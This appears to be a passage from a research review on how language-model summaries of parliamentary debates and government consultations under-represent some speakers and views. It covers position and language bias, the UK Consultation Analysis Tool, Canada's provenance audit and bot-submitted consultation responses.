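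With one level, the model combines the completed forms into a summary of the debate. With two levels, it first summarizes all the issues, all the positions, all the arguments and all the proposals separately, then combines the four summaries. This method starts with a separate form for every speaker and, unlike DivSumm's clustering by dialect, needs no group labels.

The researchers fitted a curve to show how accuracy depends on speaking order. For Claude Sonnet 4 in one pass, it is:

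ln(a / (1 − a)) = −0.174 − 4.410x + 3.311x²

Here a is how accurately the summary represents a speaker, and x runs from 0 at the start of the debate to 1 at the end. In the middle, where x is 0.5, the right side is −1.55, which gives an accuracy of 0.17. The next table gives the accuracy at the start, middle and end of a debate, calculated from the study's coefficients.

| Model | One pass | One level | Two levels |
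|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.47, 0.49, 0.45 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.44, 0.20, 0.21 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.34, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.17, 0.08, 0.55 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.07, 0.28 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

When summarizing a debate in one pass, the Claude models strongly favour early speakers, while Phi-4 and Gemma favour late ones and often leave out those in the middle entirely. GPT-5 has a much smaller bias.

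The study's coefficients show that two-level hierarchical summarization reduces order bias in every model. The study concludes the same about hierarchical summarization in general, but with one level, the advantage of the last speakers became far larger in Phi-4 and Gemma. With two levels, the accuracy gap in Claude Haiku 4.5 narrowed mainly because accuracy for early speakers fell from 0.35 to 0.26, while accuracy for speakers in the middle rose by only 0.03.

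The instruction to give equal attention had no significant effect on order bias in any model. With GPT-5, it lowered accuracy for all speakers. The coefficients imply that accuracy in the middle of a debate fell from 0.42 to 0.28, which the paper does not discuss.

Newer models may be less sensitive to order. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, had models answer questions using 20 documents, only one of which was sure to contain the answer. Moving that document changed GPT-5.2's accuracy on English questions by at most 2.1 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the small Qwen3 1.7B. But the study did not test summaries, and finding one answer is easier than representing 25 speakers fairly.

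### Language and party

Members of the European Parliament speak in many languages, so the researchers summarized each debate twice, once from the original speeches and once from the official English translations. Speakers of languages with less text online, measured by the number of Wikipedia articles, were at a disadvantage both times, though language mattered less than speaking order. The language effect was clear in the Claude models, where hierarchical summarization mostly didn't help. In Phi-4 and Gemma, accuracy in the middle of a debate was too low for language to make a visible difference.

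The researchers had expected translation to remove the disadvantage. They suspect that the official translations lost information because translators often worked through an intermediate language. The measure may also be a cause, because it always compares the English extract with the speech in its original language. A Finnish speech could therefore score lower than an English one even if the summary covered both equally well. Comparing every extract with the official English translation would help separate these explanations.

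Summaries by the Claude models also included more of what left-of-centre members had said, even after the researchers adjusted for speaking order. Most of the difference was in recall, meaning that the summaries omitted what other parties said more than they misreported it. Phi-4 showed a similar tilt, but only with hierarchical summarization, because its one-pass summaries left out too many speakers to compare parties. The researchers did not adjust the party analysis for language or speech length, which may account for some of the difference.

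### Five speeches about a night bus

An invented council debate shows how a dissenting point can disappear under either approach.

| Speaker | Speech |
|---|---|
| Adams | Keep the night bus. Hospital staff finish at one. |
| Brown | Keep it. Students can't afford taxis. |
| Cole | End it. It wakes everyone on Mill Lane. Give night workers taxi vouchers instead. |
| Diaz | Keep it. It prevents drunk driving. |
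| Evans | Keep it, but raise the fare. |

A model that gives more weight to the start and end of its input might write this summary in one pass: "Speakers said that hospital staff and students depend on the bus, and Evans proposed a higher fare." The summary omits Cole's objection and any sign of disagreement.

With two levels, Cole's form is as complete as anyone else's. But positions and proposals are summarized separately, so the final text could read, "Most speakers wanted to keep the night bus. Proposals included higher fares and taxi vouchers." Cole wanted vouchers to replace the bus, but here they look like an addition to it. With one level, Cole's position and proposal stay together, but the model still has to read all five forms in one pass and may skip the one in the middle.

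The forms do make such losses easier to trace, because someone can check whether Cole's objection was missing from the form or disappeared later. The choice of model also affects the sorting step. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) found that four models, including GPT-5.4, were about equally good at telling support from opposition in public comments but sorted the comments into very different themes.

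*Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Parliament study, measures whether a summary keeps the balance of arguments for and against each proposal. Each proposal starts at a strength of 0.5, which supporting arguments raise and opposing ones lower. If every argument has a strength of 0.2, n arguments on one side have a combined strength of 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

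In the bus debate, the four arguments for keeping the route combine to 0.59, and Cole's argument against it counts as 0.2. When support is stronger, the proposal's strength is 0.5 plus half the difference, which here is 0.70. Without Cole's argument it would be 0.80. Both values are above 0.5, so a summary that omitted his argument would pass a test of whether the proposal still has net support. The share of arguments in favour, another proposed measure, would show the omission because it would rise from 80% to 100%.

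These measures depend on software to identify whether one statement supports or attacks another. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5, which was right 68% of the time. Human annotators agreed on 77% of the pairs, so the task is hard for people too.

### ThreadSumm and nested discussions

Online discussions are harder to follow than speeches because replies branch off and topics overlap. *ThreadSumm* (Olabisi, Mitra and Agrawal, 2026) proposes a method with several steps for summarizing them. A language model lists the people, places and things in a thread, writes single facts about each, and arranges these facts in a logical order. It then drafts several summaries and scores them for coherence and coverage. The next round starts from the order of facts used in the best draft.

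ThreadSumm was tested on 250 Reddit threads and 117 threads from a question-and-answer forum, using models from 2024 or earlier. Opinion coverage was measured by sorting each thread's sentences into five clusters and counting how many clusters had a close match in the summary. On Reddit, coverage rose from 0.35 with a plain prompt to 0.54 with ThreadSumm for GPT-4 Turbo, and from 0.40 to 0.64 for Claude 3 Sonnet. For Llama 3 70B, it was 0.33 with the plain prompt and 0.32 with ThreadSumm. A simpler method that clusters comments, summarizes each cluster and combines the results did no better than the plain prompt on Reddit with any model.

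Some of the gain may come from length, since ThreadSumm's summaries averaged 169 words and the plain prompt's averaged 107. When every summary was limited to five sentences, ThreadSumm still led on ROUGE and on one of two measures of factual accuracy, but the paper doesn't report opinion coverage for these shorter summaries. The two annotators rated ThreadSumm's coverage 4.9 out of 5 and the plain prompt's 3.4, but they may also have favored longer summaries.

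One of the paper's examples shows how a summary can include more facts but omit people's opinions. In a Reddit thread, someone asks how much to pay for a 1988 Mazda, and people reply that the asking price is too high. The plain summary reports this and gives the prices they suggested. ThreadSumm's summary adds the mileage and the price of similar cars in Australia but doesn't mention that people thought the car was too expensive. A consultation summary written this way could describe a bus route in detail without saying that residents opposed its closure.

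### Remedies not yet tried on debates

These tests have not included group quotas, re-ranking with example posts or FairPO. Parliamentary debates would be well suited to testing quotas because each speaker's party and language are on record, so no one has to guess the labels. Shuffling suits separate comments better than debates, where it could put a reply before the speech it answers.

DeliberationBank suggests using its judge to train models that represent people better. This is risky because the judge does poorly on new topics, and a model could learn to exploit its errors, as with FairPO.

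Another way to summarize online deliberation is to select opinions instead of rewriting them. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* warns that a basic rule of proportional representation may not be enough. If a summary has room for seven opinions, two very popular ones may satisfy the rule by themselves, and the rule then does not ensure that the other five represent smaller groups.

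*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* describes a staged method that settles disagreements before the model writes, but it was tested only on film reviews. The method records whether each critic liked the plot, the acting and other aspects, then looks for the overall verdict with the smallest total distance from the individual ones. If the distances are simply added up, four critics who liked the plot and one who didn't produce the verdict "positive", which has a distance of 1 while "negative" has a distance of 4, and the dissent is lost before the model writes the summary.

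None of these studies measured how summarization affects contributions in AAE or less fluent English. The Parliament results come closest, but they concern speeches in other languages, which professional translators had put into standard English for half of the summaries. When a resident writes to the council in English as a second language, the model has to work with the original wording.

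## Government consultations: sorting responses into themes and auditing omissions

Several UK government bodies now have language models sort consultation responses before officials write about them. The models draw up a list of themes, then assign each response to every theme it mentions, a step called theme mapping. This leaves a better record than a prose summary, because officials can look up which themes the models found in any given response. But if the models misread a response, it is left out of the count for its theme, and officials who search for that theme won't find it.

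### How the Consultation Analysis Tool works

The Department for Transport runs about 55 consultations a year, some of which attract hundreds of thousands of responses. Its AI team built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute, and the same two organizations evaluated it. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) estimates that CAT saves 50% to 70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation. The department had rolled out the tool by April 2026, as Horton (2026) reports in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*.

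CAT first generates themes by running a language model over the same responses several times, in batches and in a new random order each time, which limits position bias. It then uses another set of prompts to merge overlapping themes. CAT also lists "golden insights", points that only a few people raise but that may matter for policy.

Officials then read a random sample of the responses and correct the list by adding, merging, rewording or deleting themes. CAT starts sorting responses only after this review. Several models classify each response, and CAT assigns a theme to it only if most of them detect that theme.

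Voting works best when the models make different mistakes. If three models each got 10% of decisions wrong independently, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). But CAT's models all come from Google's Gemini family, and if they all misread the AAE "stay" in "bus stay late", voting won't correct the error.

### How well the sorting matches people's

The evaluation scores each response by F1, an F-score calculated on themes instead of words. Suppose annotators assign "That bus be full after midnight, folks need it" to two themes, crowding and the need for a late service, and CAT finds only crowding. Precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67.

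When annotators worked without seeing CAT's answers, its average F1 across 11 questions was 0.75. CAT found 90% of the themes that people had assigned but also added many they had not, so its average precision was 0.71. In live consultations, where researchers started from CAT's answers and changed those they disagreed with, the average F1 was 0.93. Some of that increase may come from reviewers' tendency to accept an answer already in front of them, though the questions also differed.

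The department says CAT performs comparably to human experts. CAT did agree with annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, but most of those annotators were crowdworkers. Only one such comparison in the blind tests used the department's own researchers, and it covered just 50 responses. The two researchers' chance-corrected agreement was 0.77, compared with 0.60 between CAT and people.

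### Accuracy by group

The department warns that language models may do worse on responses in poor English or with slang. Members of the public raised the same worry in its earlier research and pointed out that human analysts might have the same trouble.

To look for such differences, the evaluation used about 1,200 people's answers to three questions. Researchers had recruited these respondents through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. The table shows the difference in F1 between each group and a comparison group, adjusted for the other characteristics.

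| Group | People per question | Comparison group (people) | Difference in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English not main language | 129 | English main language (1,071) | −0.01 |
| Black | 270 | White (387) | +0.02 |
| Asian | 307 | White (387) | +0.03 |
| Mixed or multiple ethnic groups | 202 | White (387) | +0.03 |
| Disabled | 226 | Not disabled (935) | +0.01 |
| Aged 60 and over | 57 | Under 30 (417) | +0.02 |
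| GCSEs or equivalent, or no formal qualifications | 76 | A-levels or equivalent (208) | +0.01 |
| Men | 576 | Women (614) | −0.01 |

Only the differences for Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents are statistically significant, and both favour the minority. The department reports no evidence of systematic bias but concedes that it can't rule bias out.

The result for language offers limited reassurance. With a standard error of 0.02, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 5 points lower to 3 points higher. Prolific's participants also need reasonable English, so people who struggle to write it are probably missing. Only seven respondents had no formal qualifications and only 11 were 70 or older, too few to analyse either group separately.

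The score is also calculated as if the annotators' answers were correct. If they and CAT both overlooked the same point in a badly spelled response, the omission would not lower the F1 score.

### Observed differences and controlled tests

These are all observed differences between people. Someone whose main language isn't English may write less or raise other subjects, and either could make a response easier or harder to sort. The department also cites *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2025), where Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao found that models' errors in coding interviews were related to who the interviewee was. The direction of the errors varied with the model and the theme. An average over about 20 themes, like the one in CAT's evaluation, could hide such differences, because an error against a group on one theme can cancel out an error in its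 favour on another.

A controlled test rewords a comment without changing its point. Yang did this with tweets in African American English and Tang and colleagues with health questions, but neither study tested how a model assigns comments to themes.

The department already has what it needs for such a test. It could have people rewrite a few hundred responses written in less fluent English, run both versions through CAT several times, and compare the themes assigned to each. The test wouldn't need demographic data, and it would also work for AAE and slang.

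CAT's existing safeguards reduce some of the risk. Officials define the consultation's key terms in the prompt, which may help the models handle unusual language. The prompts contain no demographic details, but a response's wording can still reveal the writer's dialect or first language. CAT can also flag incoherent, irrelevant or offensive responses for special attention. This helps less fluent writers if an official then reads their responses, but hurts them if officials treat the flag as a reason to set those responses aside.

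### What reviewing themes can repair

In the blind tests, CAT missed about a quarter of the themes that people had found. This is a serious error because CAT can't assign responses to a theme it has missed. An official can correct the error during the theme review by adding the missing theme, which is then available for every response.

The review is less likely to catch rare themes. For a consultation with 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each appearing in at least 5% of responses, the department's calculator suggests reading 120 responses. A point that 50 people make has about a 30% chance of not appearing in that sample, and one that ten people make has a 78% chance. To find such points, officials depend largely on CAT's own list of golden insights.

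Officials review the themes before CAT assigns responses to them, so their review can't catch assignment errors. They may approve "workers need the bus after late shifts" as a theme, and CAT may still fail to find it in "nite bus all I got after work". Checking the assignments is optional. The department argues that people's time is better spent on the themes, because respondents choose to take part and exact percentages therefore mean little. That is reasonable for a theme with 2,000 responses, but if only four people raise a point, missing one response removes a quarter of them.

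CAT's confidence intervals don't reveal these errors either. CAT repeatedly resamples the sorted responses and recalculates each theme's share, which shows how much the share would vary with a different sample of people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments mention late shifts but CAT finds only 80. The interval would run from about 6.3% to 9.7% and exclude the true share, 10%.

The department hoped that the models' own probabilities would point to doubtful assignments, but the models were almost equally certain when they were wrong.

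People also check the themes assigned by Consult, a similar tool from the UK government's Incubator for AI. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits. In a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, the median review took 23 seconds, according to the Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*. Reviewers there changed the assigned themes for 40% of responses. But they saw the AI's themes first, and 23 seconds leaves little time to work out an unfamiliar phrase.

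A smaller blind check would be a better use of the time. Officials could assign themes to a few hundred responses without seeing CAT's output. The sample should include many responses in non-standard English and many to which CAT assigned no theme.

### Tracing responses into Canada's summaries

Theme mapping shows where a response went during sorting but not whether its point reached the published report. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, proposes checking this by comparing each response with the finished summary, which doesn't require access to the sorting software.

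Mahajan applied it to Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy, in which 11,383 people gave over 64,600 responses to 26 questions. The responsible ministry sorted the responses with several language models and had staff review the work at several stages. Mahajan chose two of the eight topics and compared the English responses on each with its six-sentence official summary.

The main measure, coverage, uses embeddings. It is the cosine between a response and whichever summary sentence is closest to it:

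coverage of response i = max cos(response i, sentence j), over the six sentences j

A response's coverage is its highest similarity to any sentence in the summary, so a response with similarities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 to three sentences has a coverage of 0.6. Mahajan counts a respondent as excluded if their coverage is more than one standard deviation below the average. For comparison, the audit draws six respondents at random, treats their responses as the summary, and repeats this 2,000 times. It also extracts key phrases from the responses and the summary and checks how many appear in both.

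| Measure | Education and skills | Safe AI and public trust |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,496 | 2,757 |
| Average coverage, official summary | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| Average coverage, six random responses | 0.565 | 0.579 |
| Respondents counted as excluded | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| Respondents' key phrases found in the summary | 13.2% | 18.2% |
| Summary's key phrases found in the responses | 76.7% | 83.3% |

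Both official summaries have lower coverage than six random responses. The gap is about 2.1 standard deviations of the random results. If those results followed a bell curve, roughly 2% of random draws would score as low as the official summaries. Mahajan reports a much smaller probability, below 0.1%. The comparison also favours the random responses, because members of the public tend to write more like each other than like a government report.

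We can learn little from the excluded share alone, because in any bell-shaped distribution about 16% of people are more than one standard deviation below the average, however good the summary is.

Mahajan takes the key phrases as a sign that the summaries used the public's vocabulary but left out most of its ideas, and argues that fair compression would make the last two rows roughly equal. But six sentences can't contain more than 2,000 key phrases, so even a summary that quoted six respondents word for word would have a perfect score in the last row and a low one in the row above.

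Another measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the least movement needed to make the distribution of response embeddings match that of the summary sentence embeddings. On the trust topic, the official summary is only 0.8 standard deviations farther from the responses than the average random draw, which could easily be chance. The paper reports Gini coefficients of 0.183 and 0.148 for inequality in coverage, but with its reported averages and cut-offs for exclusion, they couldn't exceed about 0.15 and 0.13.

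### Who was lost

The differences between groups of responses are stronger evidence. Mahajan clustered the responses by similarity, and GPT-4o-mini named each cluster based on its ten most central responses.

| Topic | Cluster | Respondents | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic education and community engagement | 304 | 34.5% |
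| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Workforce skills for the digital economy | 335 | 0.0% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |

On each topic, the three worst-covered clusters contain about 95% of the excluded respondents. Most of these clusters express criticism of AI, and the same clusters are also at a disadvantage under two other embedding models. But Mahajan overstates the pattern by calling it unambiguous. The summaries covered sceptics of AI in education almost completely, while half of the respondents in a cluster that favours transparency and regulation count as excluded.

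A view with low coverage may still be in the summary, as Mahajan acknowledges. For example, "AI will destroy the teaching profession" has only moderate similarity to "concerns about job displacement", though the second may fairly summarise the first. One of the six sentences on trust reports strong scepticism, yet most responses in the distrustful cluster count as excluded. Someone would have to read those responses to decide whether that sentence represents them well enough.

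The audit also found that the shortest fifth of responses had coverage about 0.04 lower than comparable longer ones, or roughly a third of a standard deviation. Responses far from the centre of their cluster also scored lower, while those with assertive words such as "must" scored about 0.02 higher. People who answered on both topics tended to get the same result on each. The summaries excluded 154 of them on both topics, compared with about 54 expected if the two results were unrelated.

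These differences are also observational. Mahajan had no data on respondents' education or language and so doesn't treat the effects as strictly causal. A short comment may have a lower cosine similarity to the summary because it is short, even if the summary states its point exactly.

The audit leaves out some of the people most at risk because it removed responses of fewer than five words and those in French, about 160 to 170 per topic. It is also unreliable for individuals. Two embedding models agreed on whether a person was excluded in 86% to 91% of cases, but most of that agreement is about people neither model excludes. If each model excludes about 16% of people, then 28% to 43% of those excluded under one are included under the other. A comment in AAE or less fluent English could be misclassified because of its spelling.

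Mahajan's proposed remedy is the Co-creation Provenance Lab, a free tool that shows officials which clusters a draft covers poorly and recalculates the scores as they revise it. The paper doesn't report a test in which anyone used the tool to improve a summary. Such a test would need a fixed cut-off for exclusion. The current one moves with the average, so a revision that raised everyone's coverage equally would leave just as many people counted as excluded.

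### What outsiders can check

Canada published the responses under an open licence, which made the audit possible. Anyone can search them for an argument, count how often it occurs and check whether the summary mentions it.

They can also check the wording of the summary. According to the education summary, "critical thinking, ethical reasoning and interdisciplinary skills were emphasized over narrow technical training". In Mahajan's analysis, the respondents closest to this sentence wanted the humanities to replace training focused on AI, which is a more radical demand. But the sentence gives no count, so outsiders can't tell whether it is based on 50 responses or 500, or compare the ministry's count with their own.

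Outsiders also can't tell whether a view is missing because the models sorted it wrongly or because an official saw it and left it out. Mahajan attributes the gaps to the way language models summarize, but the ministry used the models' output to help draft its report, so the audit can't separate the software's effects from those of staff decisions. Publishing the themes assigned to each response would settle much of this.

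The ministry aimed for at least 90% accuracy in sorting, but the actual accuracy may have been lower. Even at 90%, about 6,500 responses could be in the wrong category. Without a breakdown, outsiders can't tell whether the errors mainly affected short or less fluent responses.

Exact counts can also mislead, because readers may mistake a share of respondents for a share of the public. For this reason, the Department for Transport advises its staff to write "a dominant view was" instead of giving a percentage. A report could use such phrases in the text and put the counts in an annex with a clear warning.

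Other consultations are harder to check because the responses aren't public. This was true of a UK-wide consultation examined in *The tobacco industry at the health–environment nexus*, a study of how companies argued against a ban on disposable vapes. The study had to rely on submissions from 13 organizations, which a journalist had obtained through a freedom of information request.

### When most of the responses are fake

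That consultation, which ran from October to December 2023, also shows how mass submissions can defeat proportional representation. It received 118,756 responses, but the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) classed 90,835 of them (76%) as fraudulent bot submissions. Some bypassed the online form's normal path, and many were duplicates sent in rapid succession from a few internet addresses.

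Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath later studied the case (University of Bath, *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation*, 2026). Almost all the flagged responses answered only three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes (Bot Mutiny, *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation*, 2026). Maani and Gilmore could not verify the government's classification or identify the sender.

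Among the remaining respondents who answered the question, 79.6% supported restrictions and 18% opposed them. If all 27,921 of them had answered, including the fake responses would have cut support to about 19%. A proportional summary with ten places would then have given opponents eight places instead of two.

In this case, though, the flagged responses contained only ticked boxes, so they could have distorted the counts but would have given a summarizer nothing to select. Some news reports called the programs AI bots, but the government's account doesn't mention AI, and ticking boxes doesn't require it.

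Fake responses that contain text are a greater danger to theme mapping, since they could inflate a theme or create a new one. *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (Generation Without Tobacco, 2026), from a campaign group, reports that this has already happened in an EU consultation. A language model can word every copy differently, so a search for duplicates may find very few.

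Organized campaigns pose a different problem, because the people who take part may be real. In an earlier UK consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns, a figure quoted in Central de Noticias Madariaga's *Hacen una encuesta oficial para saber qué opina la gente* (2026). A proportional summary would have had almost no room for the other 2,444. But deleting every campaign response would exclude people who submitted a prepared text they agreed with, perhaps because they weren't confident enough in English to write their own.

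Filters that judge responses by their writing are therefore risky for the people fair summarization is meant to protect. The government relied mainly on how the responses arrived, which is safer, although people who share a library's internet connection may look suspicious if judged on that alone. IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses* notes that stricter identity checks could discourage genuine respondents.

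A summary can avoid some of these problems by stating each argument once, however many copies arrive, and giving separate counts of the individual, campaign and suspected automated responses containing it. Officials would still have to decide which count each response belongs in.
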